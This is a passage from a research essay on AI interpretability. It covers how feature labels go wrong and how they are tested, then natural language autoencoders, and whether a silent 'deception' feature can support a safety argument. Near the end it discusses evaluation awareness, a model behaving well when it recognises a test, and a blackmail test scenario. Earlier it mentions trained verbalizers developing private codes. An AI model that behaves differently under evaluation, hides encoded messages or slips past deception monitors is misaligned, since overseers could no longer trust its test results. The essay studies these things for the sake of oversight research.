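These percentages are rough because Karne was the only judge and could see which alphabet each miss involved. The check also left out sentences on which the feature was active in every version. If the named concept were also missing from 42% of those, poor labels would be a general problem rather than one specific to the misses.

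The two kinds of problem need different remedies. A better label would fix the "emergency preparedness" case. For "mice", a more careful labeller could add "unreliable in Serbian Cyrillic", which would make the label more accurate but wouldn't help anyone who needed to detect mice in Cyrillic text. Karne suggests giving labellers top examples from several languages, which might reveal both kinds of problem.

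Karne also repeated the analysis with labels from Gemini Flash Lite. The ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses at layer 53 was 1.36, almost the same as with Claude's labels, and Karne takes this as a sign that the failure lies in the features. That may be right, but the second labeller adds little evidence for it, because whether a feature is active doesn't depend on its label. The labels only decided which features stayed in the test, and keeping every feature made no significant difference to the ratio.

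### When machine labellers agree

Claude labelled one of Karne's features "Olympic athletes", and Gemini labelled it "Olympic athletes and comebacks". Such agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct if the two labellers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose every labeller is right about 70% of features, and each feature has ten plausible wrong labels. If labellers make their mistakes independently, they will rarely choose the same wrong label. Suppose instead that 20% of features mislead every labeller, for example because a particular word always appears in passages about one topic. If each labeller is right about 87.5% of the remaining features, its overall accuracy is still 70%.

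| Kind of mistake | Chance that a label is right if two labellers agree | If three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | 99.9% |
| Shared on 20% of features | 75% | 73% |

If some features mislead every labeller in the same way, agreement among three labellers is slightly weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between two. The labellers always agree on the wrong label for those features, but each added labeller might make a mistake on an ordinary feature and so prevent unanimous agreement on the correct label.

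Different language models may make the same labelling mistakes because they were trained on much of the same web text, some were trained on one another's output, and they often label from the same passages under similar instructions. Human labellers also share the passages, but they haven't all learned from the same body of text.

van der Ben and colleagues measured what happens when only the labeller changes. They gave Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini identical passages and instructions, then had Gemini score both sets of labels. Average detection scores were almost the same in the smaller of the two models studied (0.643 and 0.637), and the two labellers did well and badly on largely the same features, with reliability coefficients of 0.75 and 0.85. This could mean that some features are easier for anyone to describe, or that the labellers have the same blind spots. Changing the labeller altered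 the meaning of the labels more than giving the same labeller a new set of top examples did, so the choice of model clearly has some effect.

Kim and colleagues built a tool that uses agreement between machine labellers as a sign of reliability. It compares labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. A program splits each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and gives the feature a consensus score from 0 to 1. If each labeller wrote one phrase, the score would be 1 if all three matched and 0.33 if only two did. The labellers worked from partly different examples, which makes their agreement somewhat more informative, but Kim and colleagues still warn that it may reflect shared biases.

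Three experts used the tool to judge the features. By automatic scores alone, 58% of the features with no coherent pattern counted as well explained, while the experts recognised between 67% and 87% of these features as incoherent. A co-author settled each answer in the key for this comparison after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, so the key partly depended on a language model.

Machine consensus also influenced one of the experts checking it, who read the consensus before the passages. For a feature with the consensus label "missing", this expert looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, as happened with two other features. The two experts who read the passages first showed no such pattern. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but they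 fit the earlier experiments on blurred pictures, in which a poor first guess made it harder to reach a better one. Kim and colleagues suggest showing the evidence before the consensus, which adds no work.

Agreement between labellers is more informative when they are likely to make different mistakes. A researcher could vary the passages, the language of the instructions and the training data, or use a person as one of the labellers. Two models from different companies provide much less variety than one might expect if they are given the same prompt and the same ten passages.

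### Descriptions without examples

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that doesn't show a labeller any examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to turn activations into English and back again:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives the model's activations on one token, in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a description.
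2. The reconstructor, another copy cut off at the layer under study, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

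A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A natural language autoencoder describes everything it can about one moment in a text, whereas a feature label is written once and can be reused without further computation. The autoencoder also needs a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, after an initial stage of fine-tuning, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

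The method removes some of the observer effects that distort feature labels. Nobody chooses top-activating passages, so a description can't be too narrow because weaker ones were left out, and the verbalizer doesn't have to infer what twenty passages have in common. The verbalizer also isn't asked whether the model is thinking about, say, deception, which might prompt it to report some. Avoiding such questions matters because rewording a question could shift scores by ten percentage points in related systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to answer questions about activations.

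The way training begins reintroduces vocabulary and prior beliefs. Nothing in the reconstruction objective requires readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude for the features that a language model would be using to predict the next words, rather than for plain summaries of the text. They say that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

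*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points to a second influence, a penalty during later training that keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. Claude's instructions suggested genre signals as one kind of feature and required the last item to describe the very end of the text, and the finished system's descriptions still follow both. Its description of Claude Opus 4.6 at work on a rhyming couplet mentions an "informal, playful poetry collection format" and ends with a paragraph on the final token. Opus 4.6 may well represent both the genre and the final token, but the verbalizer had learned to mention them before it was rewarded for accuracy.

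The content still goes beyond imitation of Claude. Initial training alone gives an FVE of only 0.3 to 0.4, so the later stage adds a lot of information. In the couplet, the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to a mouse-related rhyme about half the time.

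The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, the system wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Given the theme, a language model can easily generate plausible details, much as a labeller uses prior expectations to fill in what the examples leave open.

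The reconstructor only weakly discourages false details. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a worse problem in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. Verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, false wording that the reconstruction relied on. For example, if "king" reliably led the reconstructor to the right activations, the verbalizer could keep writing "king" for texts that didn't mention one.

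Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes and found little sign of any. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. This is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words, but much weaker evidence against false claims that work as a code, because a false statement about a king, for example, would still be about a king after any of these changes.

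Training several verbalizers on different initial summaries would help to separate what the activations contain from what the verbalizers learned from those summaries. One could start from Claude's summaries, another from summaries written by people, and a third from summaries in Serbian. A claim that appeared in all three verbalizers' descriptions of the same activations would depend less on the style of any one set of summaries, although all three verbalizers would still be copies of the same model.

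The last observer is the person who reads the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and trusting a specific claim more when it appears on several tokens. This is sensible because true claims recurred more often than false ones. But a reader who picks themes out of several thousand words of description, some of it false, has at least as much room for interpretation as a labeller with twenty passages. A reader looking for deception will notice it more easily than one who isn't, unless they decide in advance what would count as deception and how often it has to appear.

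## How a label can be tested

To test a label such as "deception", a reader first decides what would count as deception, then collects inputs the labeller hasn't seen, writes down which of them fit the label, and compares that list with the feature's activations. No observer can influence the activations, but a person or a language model still has to judge whether each input fits the label, which is easy for "dog" and hard for "deception". Someone also has to choose the inputs, and almost any label can pass if they are chosen poorly.

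### Recall and precision

A feature can respond to inputs that don't fit its label, and it can fail to respond to inputs that do. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measure the two errors with standard statistics:

recall = inputs that fit the label and activate the feature ÷ all inputs that activate the feature

precision = inputs that fit the label and activate the feature ÷ all inputs that fit the label

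In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 300 show animals. Of these, 100 show dogs, 20 of the dogs are terriers, and 5 of the terriers are Yorkshire terriers. A feature is active only on the 20 terriers.

| Label | Pictures that fit | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire terrier | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Terrier | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
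| Animal | 300 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Overlap, usually called intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Of the three measures, only overlap singles out "terrier".

People often test a label by checking whether it describes the top-activating examples. Here those are all terriers, so "dog" and "animal" both get perfect scores. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this method measures only recall. Even that measurement is incomplete, because it leaves out the weaker activations.

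Most of Wason's students tested their rules only on examples that fit them. Testing a label the same way, only on inputs written to fit it, measures just its precision, so the label "Yorkshire terrier" gets a perfect score.

### Scores that a wrong label can pass

Oikarinen and colleagues used the two kinds of error to test the scores themselves. They started with a list marking which inputs contain a neuron's correct concept. They then deleted a random half of the marks to imitate a label that is too narrow, or added random marks until the number doubled to imitate one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often some common scores did so, averaged over vision and language networks.

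| Score | Fell when half the marks were missing | Fell when the marks doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% of neurons | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Using real broader categories gave nearly the same results as adding random extra marks.

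Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. If a feature is active on 20 of 100,000 inputs, a label that covers those 20 and 20 inactive ones is still correct for 99.98% of all inputs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active inputs and its accuracy on inactive ones, is 99.99%.

The fifth row matters most for published work, because many studies score labels on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs of each kind. If a label wrongly covers one input in 1,000, 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including such a case.

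Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, for example, but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. In a second comparison, the researchers used neurons whose function they already knew, such as neurons in a classifier's final layer that each stand for one category. Correlation on all inputs was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, with a score of 0.88 out of 1. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66.

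### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

In three widely used tests of labels for language-model features, a language model (the scorer) makes predictions from the label. Paulo and colleagues illustrate the tests with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

Detection works as follows:

1. Draw 100 passages on which the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it is inactive.
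2. Show the scorer the label and five passages at a time, with no words highlighted.
3. Have it answer 1 or 0 for each passage. A sentence about the Patriots' tight end should get a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* a 0.
4. Count the share of correct answers.

Because half the passages are active, this share is a form of balanced accuracy, so it can also be high for labels that are too broad. In the terrier example, "dog" is right about every active picture and about 92% of the inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.96. "Yorkshire terrier" scores only 0.63, even though every Yorkshire terrier activates the feature and most dogs don't.

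Fuzzing uses only passages that activate the feature. The tester marks the words that activate it in some passages and randomly chosen words that don't in others. The scorer then uses the label to judge whether the marks are right. In the football example, a mark around "running backs" is right and one around "about" is wrong. This exposes labels that describe the topic of a passage when the feature responds to a particular word. If a feature responds to "wait", the label "reasoning" may do well on detection but gives the scorer little reason to prefer a mark on "wait" to one on "therefore". Fuzzing can't reveal that a label also fits many inactive passages, because the scorer never sees any.

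Simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, is a more demanding test. The scorer must predict how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation is also expensive. EleutherAI, the group behind detection and fuzzing, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its own methods and the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

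To save money, researchers have usually run simulation on a mix of top-activating and random passages, which hides overly broad labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, found fairly low F1 scores for labels with very high simulation scores.

The three tests rank labels differently. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between detection and fuzzing, 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation. A label with a high detection score may therefore not accurately indicate which words activate the feature, or how strongly.

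A stricter test replaces a feature's real activations with predictions made from its label while the model runs. If the label captured everything important, the model would work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from an attempt at this. A label can therefore be accurate enough to sort passages without being accurate enough to replace the feature.

### Correlation over a whole dataset

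Correlation did best in the sanity checks, but it needs a judgement about every input in the dataset. For one neuron and one label, paying people to judge 50,000 pictures would cost about $600, according to *Beyond Top Activations*. The quantity to estimate is

correlation = average of (activation − mean activation) × (fit − mean fit) ÷ (spread of activations × spread of fit)

where fit is 1 if the picture contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

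A small random sample would be cheaper to judge, but it would often contain no examples of the concept. If 50 of 50,000 pictures show a lizard, a random sample of 180 has a better than 80% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative pictures more often and then corrects for the resulting bias. They used SigLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, to estimate which pictures contained the concept. They favoured pictures for which this estimate and the neuron's activation were both far from average. A picture that was 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counted for a hundredth as much. In the final version, they also drew a fifth of the sample at random, so that any picture could be chosen even if SigLIP had missed the concept in it.

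The second problem is that raters make mistakes. An early version of the study, with half as many neurons and half as many pictures for each, found an error rate of 13%, compared with 23% in the final version.

Bayes' rule shows what to make of several imperfect answers about one picture. With an error rate of 23%, and a prior of 5% that any given picture contains a lizard, suppose two raters say yes and one says no:

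chance of these answers if there is a lizard = 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.136

chance of these answers if there is no lizard = 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.041

chance of a lizard = (0.05 × 0.136) ÷ (0.05 × 0.136 + 0.95 × 0.041) = 0.15

So a picture that most raters call a lizard probably doesn't show one. The table gives the other cases, with the earlier error rate for comparison.

| Raters who say yes | Chance of a lizard, 23% error | Chance of a lizard, 13% error |
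|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 66% | 94% |
| 2 of 3 | 15% | 26% |
| 1 of 3 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

A simple majority vote would do badly here. If 50 of 1,000 pictures showed lizards, it would pick out about 43 of them but also wrongly include about 128 other pictures. Each label's score would then depend mostly on pictures that don't contain the concept.

This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. The kappa values for the same kind of task suggest that raters tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, so the figure for three yes votes should probably be lower than 66%.

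The prior is also a judgement, and it can outweigh the raters' votes. The researchers prefer to take it from SigLIP. If SigLIP gave a picture a 60% chance of containing a lizard, the same two yes votes and one no would put the chance at 83% instead of 15%. In the early version, the best method, Linear Explanations, had an average score for a vision transformer of 0.15 with a fixed prior and 0.24 with SigLIP's. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so the test may partly reward labels for agreeing with SigLIP. But it also came first with the fixed prior, though by less, so this circularity probably doesn't explain the ranking.

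The best labels in *Beyond Top Activations* had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with neurons' activations, so they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. Rater errors lower this figure, and a yes-or-no concept can't capture how strongly a neuron responds. But in an automatic evaluation without human raters, the best single-concept labels still reached only 0.24 and 0.30 in the two networks. Linear Explanations was the only method in the study designed to describe the whole range of activations. Two newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to the newer methods' focus on the examples that activate a neuron most.

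Importance sampling and Bayes' rule together cut the cost about fortyfold, to $2.16 for each neuron and label. According to the study's supplement, the expected error in the correlation is 20% to 25% at that price, with three raters and 180 pictures. A true value of 0.20 could easily come out as 0.16 or 0.24. This precision is enough to compare methods across 100 neurons, but anyone relying on one neuron's label should pay for more ratings.

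### Inputs chosen to prove the label wrong

Random passages where the feature is inactive rarely test a label well, because most are unrelated to it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead searched for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. If the inactive pictures in the terrier example were all spaniels and beagles, the detection score for "dog" would drop from 0.96 to 0.50, the same as guessing.

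They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore a feature's additional meanings. This is compatible with the evidence that labels based on top examples are too narrow, because one label can be both. If a feature responds to "wait" wherever it occurs, the label "reasoning" is too narrow because it leaves out "wait" in a cake recipe, and too broad because it covers reasoning that doesn't contain the word. To fix this, they split a label into components and revise it repeatedly.

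Someone still has to decide what counts as a near miss. For the label "coffee", a search by meaning would suggest tea and cocoa, a search by spelling would suggest coffins, and each would probably miss what the other found. The tester therefore needs some idea of how the label might be wrong. The labeller may be the person least likely to have one, but asking someone else to propose the near misses takes little effort.

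When thousands of features are tested, some will pass by luck. Khera proposes a statistical procedure for this problem in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. The tester repeatedly compares the model's behaviour with and without a feature, and may stop after any number of comparisons without raising the risk of a false alarm. A further step limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. The procedure would filter out many chance matches, but a feature that responds to the word "secret" and is mislabelled "deception" could still pass, because removing it might really change how the model writes about deceiving people.

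### Separate scores for inputs and outputs

A label such as "hair" may correctly describe what a feature makes the model write but not what activates it. Huang and colleagues tested these two claims separately. In the first test, they checked whether a neuron is active on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. In the second, they changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affects how the model handles the concept.

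Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed the idea into four scores, each from 0 to 1:

- Clarity: whether passages that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than random text does.
- Responsiveness: whether natural passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than passages that don't.
- Purity: whether the feature's strong activations are reserved for the concept.
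- Faithfulness: whether steering the feature makes the concept appear more often in the model's output.

Faithfulness compares how often the concept appears in outputs when the feature is steered with how often it appears when the feature is switched off. If 10% of outputs contain the concept with the feature off, and 25% do at the most effective steering setting, the score is (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.17.

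Different ways of writing labels do well on different scores. These are averages for 1,000 random SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Top-activating examples, with a revised prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

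Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes are best at predicting the effects of steering and worst on clarity. Faithfulness is low overall, which may be due to weak steering effects as well as bad labels.

Comparing the scores also helps to identify what is wrong with a label. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years' experience under one's belt, but its label is "belt". The label is close enough to score high on responsiveness and purity in natural text, but its clarity is low because a language model asked to write about belts produces passages about trousers. A single score can hide such problems. When Puri and colleagues took the top tenth of a set of neurons by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than average, and purity was worse.

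In these tests, GPT-4o mini rated the concept in each passage as absent, partly present or clearly present. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the "absent" ratings but only 45% of the "partly present" ones. The researchers discarded the "partly present" passages, which makes the scores more reliable but removes the borderline cases where labellers are most likely to disagree. This makes the test easier for a label like "deception", where the main dispute is over which cases count.

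### Steering as a test

Steering seems to offer the most direct test of a label, because anyone can read the output. If a feature represents coffee, strengthening it should make the model write about coffee. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, published in January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each, and labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for Neuronpedia. A steering coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, a positive one strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

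| Label | What activated the feature | What steering did |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Coffee words in English, German and Japanese | The model's favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography | Suppression removed "exposure" from an answer about camera settings |
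| "references to coffee" | Words with "coff", including "coffin" | Suppression removed "coffin" from a sentence about a funeral, leaving words like "casket" |
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | Not reported | The favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at 2 |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | "Racing Pigeon", among others | The example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

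The basic method worked. For the first feature, activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences, each more closely related to coffee than the last. Features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also behaved much as their labels implied.

In the "coffin" result, steering added to the evidence from activations. Both point to the letters "coff", and together they refute the coffee label. But this depended on the prompt. If the researchers had only suppressed the feature while the model wrote about breakfast, coffee would presumably have disappeared from the text and the label would have passed the test. Another feature, labelled "Morocco", turned out to affect words containing "mor", such as "morsel" and "morals".

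The tennis and pigeon results are harder to interpret. The label may be wrong, the coefficient may be unsuitable, or the feature may respond to pigeons without making the model mention them. The useful range of coefficients can be narrow. One feature, supposedly for coffee's effects on health, made the model name coffee at a coefficient of 5 and hot tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was starting to break down. A tester who tries several coefficients and reports the best result gives the label several chances to pass.

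Chance is another possible explanation. Ronge and colleagues present individual outputs with a fixed random seed, and any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer. Sampling 100 continuations at each steering strength, and 100 more with a random direction of equal strength, would show whether steering with the feature makes tennis more common than random steering does. Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison between SAE features and random ones at equal steering strength, measuring how much easier it was for a language model to guess a feature's label from steered text than from ordinary text. The improvement was larger for SAE features, including many whose labels scored badly when tested on the inputs that activate them.

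Other labels failed tests that did not involve steering. Ronge and colleagues found five features in one layer with labels about coffee, and chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. For three of the five labels, a feature with a different label responded most strongly to the chosen text. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but different activations and different effects on the output. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Counting how often a feature is active takes very little computation and would have shown that this label was wrong.

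The researchers picked these examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail. But the examples do show that a convincing demonstration with one feature is weak evidence about other features.

### Matching the test to the observer's mistake

Each of the influences on a labeller tends to produce a particular kind of error, and no single test exposes them all.

| How the label went wrong | A test likely to expose it | A test likely to miss it |
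|---|---|---|
| The labeller saw only top examples | Detection or correlation over the whole activation range | Rating the top examples again |
| The labeller named the topic instead of the word | Fuzzing, or putting the word in unrelated text | Detection on ordinary text |
| The labeller preferred a familiar, broad category | Close negatives | Random negatives |
| The labeller expected or wanted the concept | Inputs and predictions fixed beforehand, with blinded raters | Steered text read by someone who knows the label |
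| The labeller described inputs when the feature is better described by its output | Steering, with a random direction for comparison | Any test of activation alone |
| The labeller knew only one language or culture | Inputs written by people from others | Any test set from the same language or culture |

The last kind of error is the easiest to overlook, because a label that holds in only one language or culture will pass a test drawn from that language or culture. An English test would have revealed no problem with most of the features in the Serbian experiment. The judge can add to the problem. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model might describe a feature that responds to a concept in English as representing the concept itself, and mention the language only when it isn't English. Such a model would label a feature that detected mice only in English text "mice", but would give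 its Serbian counterpart the more accurate label "mice, in Serbian".

Translating a passage can test whether a label holds across languages, but not necessarily across cultures. The German and Japanese texts that activated the coffee feature were translations of one English passage about a barista, cappuccinos, latte art and fair-trade plantations. They are good evidence that the feature isn't limited to English, but all three versions describe the same sort of café. A description of an Ethiopian coffee ceremony, written in Amharic by someone who grew up with it, would test both.

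The total score can hide a label's failure on such passages if they make up only a small part of the test set. If 95% of the passages are in English and the label predicts 90% of those correctly, it can do no better than guessing on the rest and still score 88% overall. A separate score for each language would reveal the failure, provided each language has enough passages to give a reliable figure.

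## What labels can support in a safety argument

A label that predicts 88% of test passages correctly is good enough for browsing a directory of features. A safety argument can require much more, especially if it relies on a feature staying inactive. Suppose a company wants to show that its model deceived nobody during a month-long trial. Its engineers monitored a feature labelled "deception" throughout, the feature never became active, and the company concludes that the model was honest.

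### From a silent feature to an honest model

The company's conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

1. The feature's activation stayed below a stated threshold on every token the model read or wrote.
2. The feature responds to deception, as its label implies.
3. It responds when the model itself deceives someone, and not just to text about deception.
4. It responds to nearly every kind of deception that could have occurred in the trial, in every language the model used.
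5. The model doesn't sometimes use other features instead of this one for the same kinds of deception.
6. The person who reads the conclusion means the same thing by "deception" as the labeller did.

The engineers can check premise 1 by looking at the recorded activations. The other five premises depend on what the feature responds to and what people mean by its label.

Premise 2 fails if the label is wrong. If a search for deception finds a feature that responds to the word "secret", that feature will stay inactive during any lie that doesn't use the word.

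Premise 3 can fail even when the label accurately describes every top-activating example. Those examples might all describe deception by other people, as in spy novels and news reports about fraud. A model that lies about its own work might write only "All tests passed", which doesn't mention deception. The labeller could not tell from the examples whether the feature represents the subject of deception or the act of deceiving.

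Premise 4 fails if the label is true of only some cases. The feature might respond to false statements but not to true statements chosen to mislead, or to lies in English but not in Serbian. A labeller whose culture treats flattering a customer as ordinary courtesy wouldn't think to include flattery in the test passages, so nobody would learn whether the feature responds to it. Premise 6 might also fail if a reader of the conclusion counts flattery as deception.

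Premise 5 has little to do with the label. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because many neurons contribute to the answer. If a model's representation of deception is similarly spread out, one correctly labelled feature could be inactive while other features represent the deception. An SAE also doesn't reconstruct all of the model's activations.

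If each of premises 2 to 6 had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. A false premise would make the feature's inactivity weaker evidence than the company thinks, and possibly no evidence at all, but it wouldn't show that the model deceived anyone.

### How much the silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence once someone has estimated how often the feature misses deception:

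chance of deception after silence = (prior × miss rate) ÷ [prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Suppose 5% of transcripts involve deception, and the feature is wrongly active on 5% of honest transcripts. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 500 are deceptive and 9,500 are honest, and the feature is inactive on 9,025 of the honest ones. The table shows the results at three miss rates. All figures are hypothetical.

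| Deceptive transcripts the feature misses | Missed, out of 500 | Chance of deception if the feature is silent | Chance of deception if it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 0.6% | 49% |
| 40% | 200 | 2.2% | 39% |
| 80% | 400 | 4.2% | 17% |

The company starts with a 5% estimate that a transcript is deceptive. If a feature that misses 10% of deceptive transcripts does not activate, that estimate falls to about a ninth of its starting value. If the feature misses 80%, the estimate barely changes. At a miss rate of 95%, it would not change at all, because the feature would fail to activate equally often on honest and deceptive transcripts.

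The safety argument therefore depends on the miss rate, which cannot be estimated from top-activating examples because the feature is active on all of them by definition. To estimate it, a tester needs transcripts in which the model is known to have deceived someone, found without using the feature. If the feature is active on all of 30 such transcripts, the tester can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. For the chance of deception when the feature is inactive to be as low as 0.1%, the miss rate would have to be below about 1.8%. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 165 deceptive transcripts with no misses.

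Those limits also depend on the test transcripts resembling the ones the company cares about. Suppose the feature misses 10% of deceptive transcripts in English and 60% in other languages, which make up 5% of the total. The overall miss rate is 12.5%, so a transcript that doesn't activate the feature seems to have a 0.7% chance of being deceptive. If the transcript is in one of the other languages, the chance is actually 3.2%.

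Monitoring a second deception feature might help. If each feature independently misses 40% of cases, both will miss only 16%, and the chance of deception when neither activates is about 0.9%. But if one labeller chose both features using the same set of English stories, they may well miss the same lies, in which case the second feature adds nothing.

Lowering the activation threshold also reduces misses but raises more false alarms. That would be worthwhile for a company that wants to treat an inactive feature as evidence that the model isn't being deceptive, provided the company has the resources to investigate the alarms. A lower threshold won't help detect a kind of deception that doesn't activate the feature at all.

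### A label as a lead

The feature that misses 80% of deceptive transcripts is still useful for deciding which transcripts to review. It is active on 575 of the 10,000 transcripts, and 100 of those are deceptive. A reviewer who picked 575 transcripts at random would expect to find about 29 deceptive ones.

The reviewer would judge each transcript by reading it, checking the facts or rerunning the model, so the label could be quite wrong without making that judgment wrong. If the feature labeled "deception" turned out to respond to the word "secret", the reviewer would waste some time and probably notice the mistake.

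The reviewer couldn't call the other 9,425 transcripts clean, because 400 of them are deceptive. A team that finds real problems by following a label will naturally come to trust it, and may start to feel reassured when the labeled feature doesn't activate. But finding 100 true cases doesn't show how many the team missed.

### Evaluation awareness

The laboratories' best-documented safety uses of internal evidence concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can score higher than its behaviour outside tests warrants.

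*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector (a direction in the model's activations) for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

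The researchers supplied the name "evaluation awareness" and checked it against the change in behaviour. This is much better evidence than a set of matching passages, but the interpretation of the 8% still depends on whether the name is accurate. If the vector also carried general caution, subtracting it would make the model more reckless everywhere, and part of the 8% would never occur in real use. Subtracting vectors for other concepts at the same strength is one way to find out how much of the rise is specific to evaluation awareness.

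Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written descriptions. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a second language model grade the description for each token. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as evaluation-aware.

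One case was a well-known blackmail test, in which the model reads that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. One description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The verbalizer wrote that description, though it sounds like a confession from the model, and the verbalizer can invent details.

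The grader's instructions defined what counted as awareness, and the difficult part was separating a reference to a test from a description of the task's format. In the published examples, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as aware, while a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format did not. The distinction makes sense, because GPQA is a set of hard science questions used mostly to test AI models, whereas chemistry exams are written for students. But a model can recognise the style of a question without concluding that someone is testing it at that moment.

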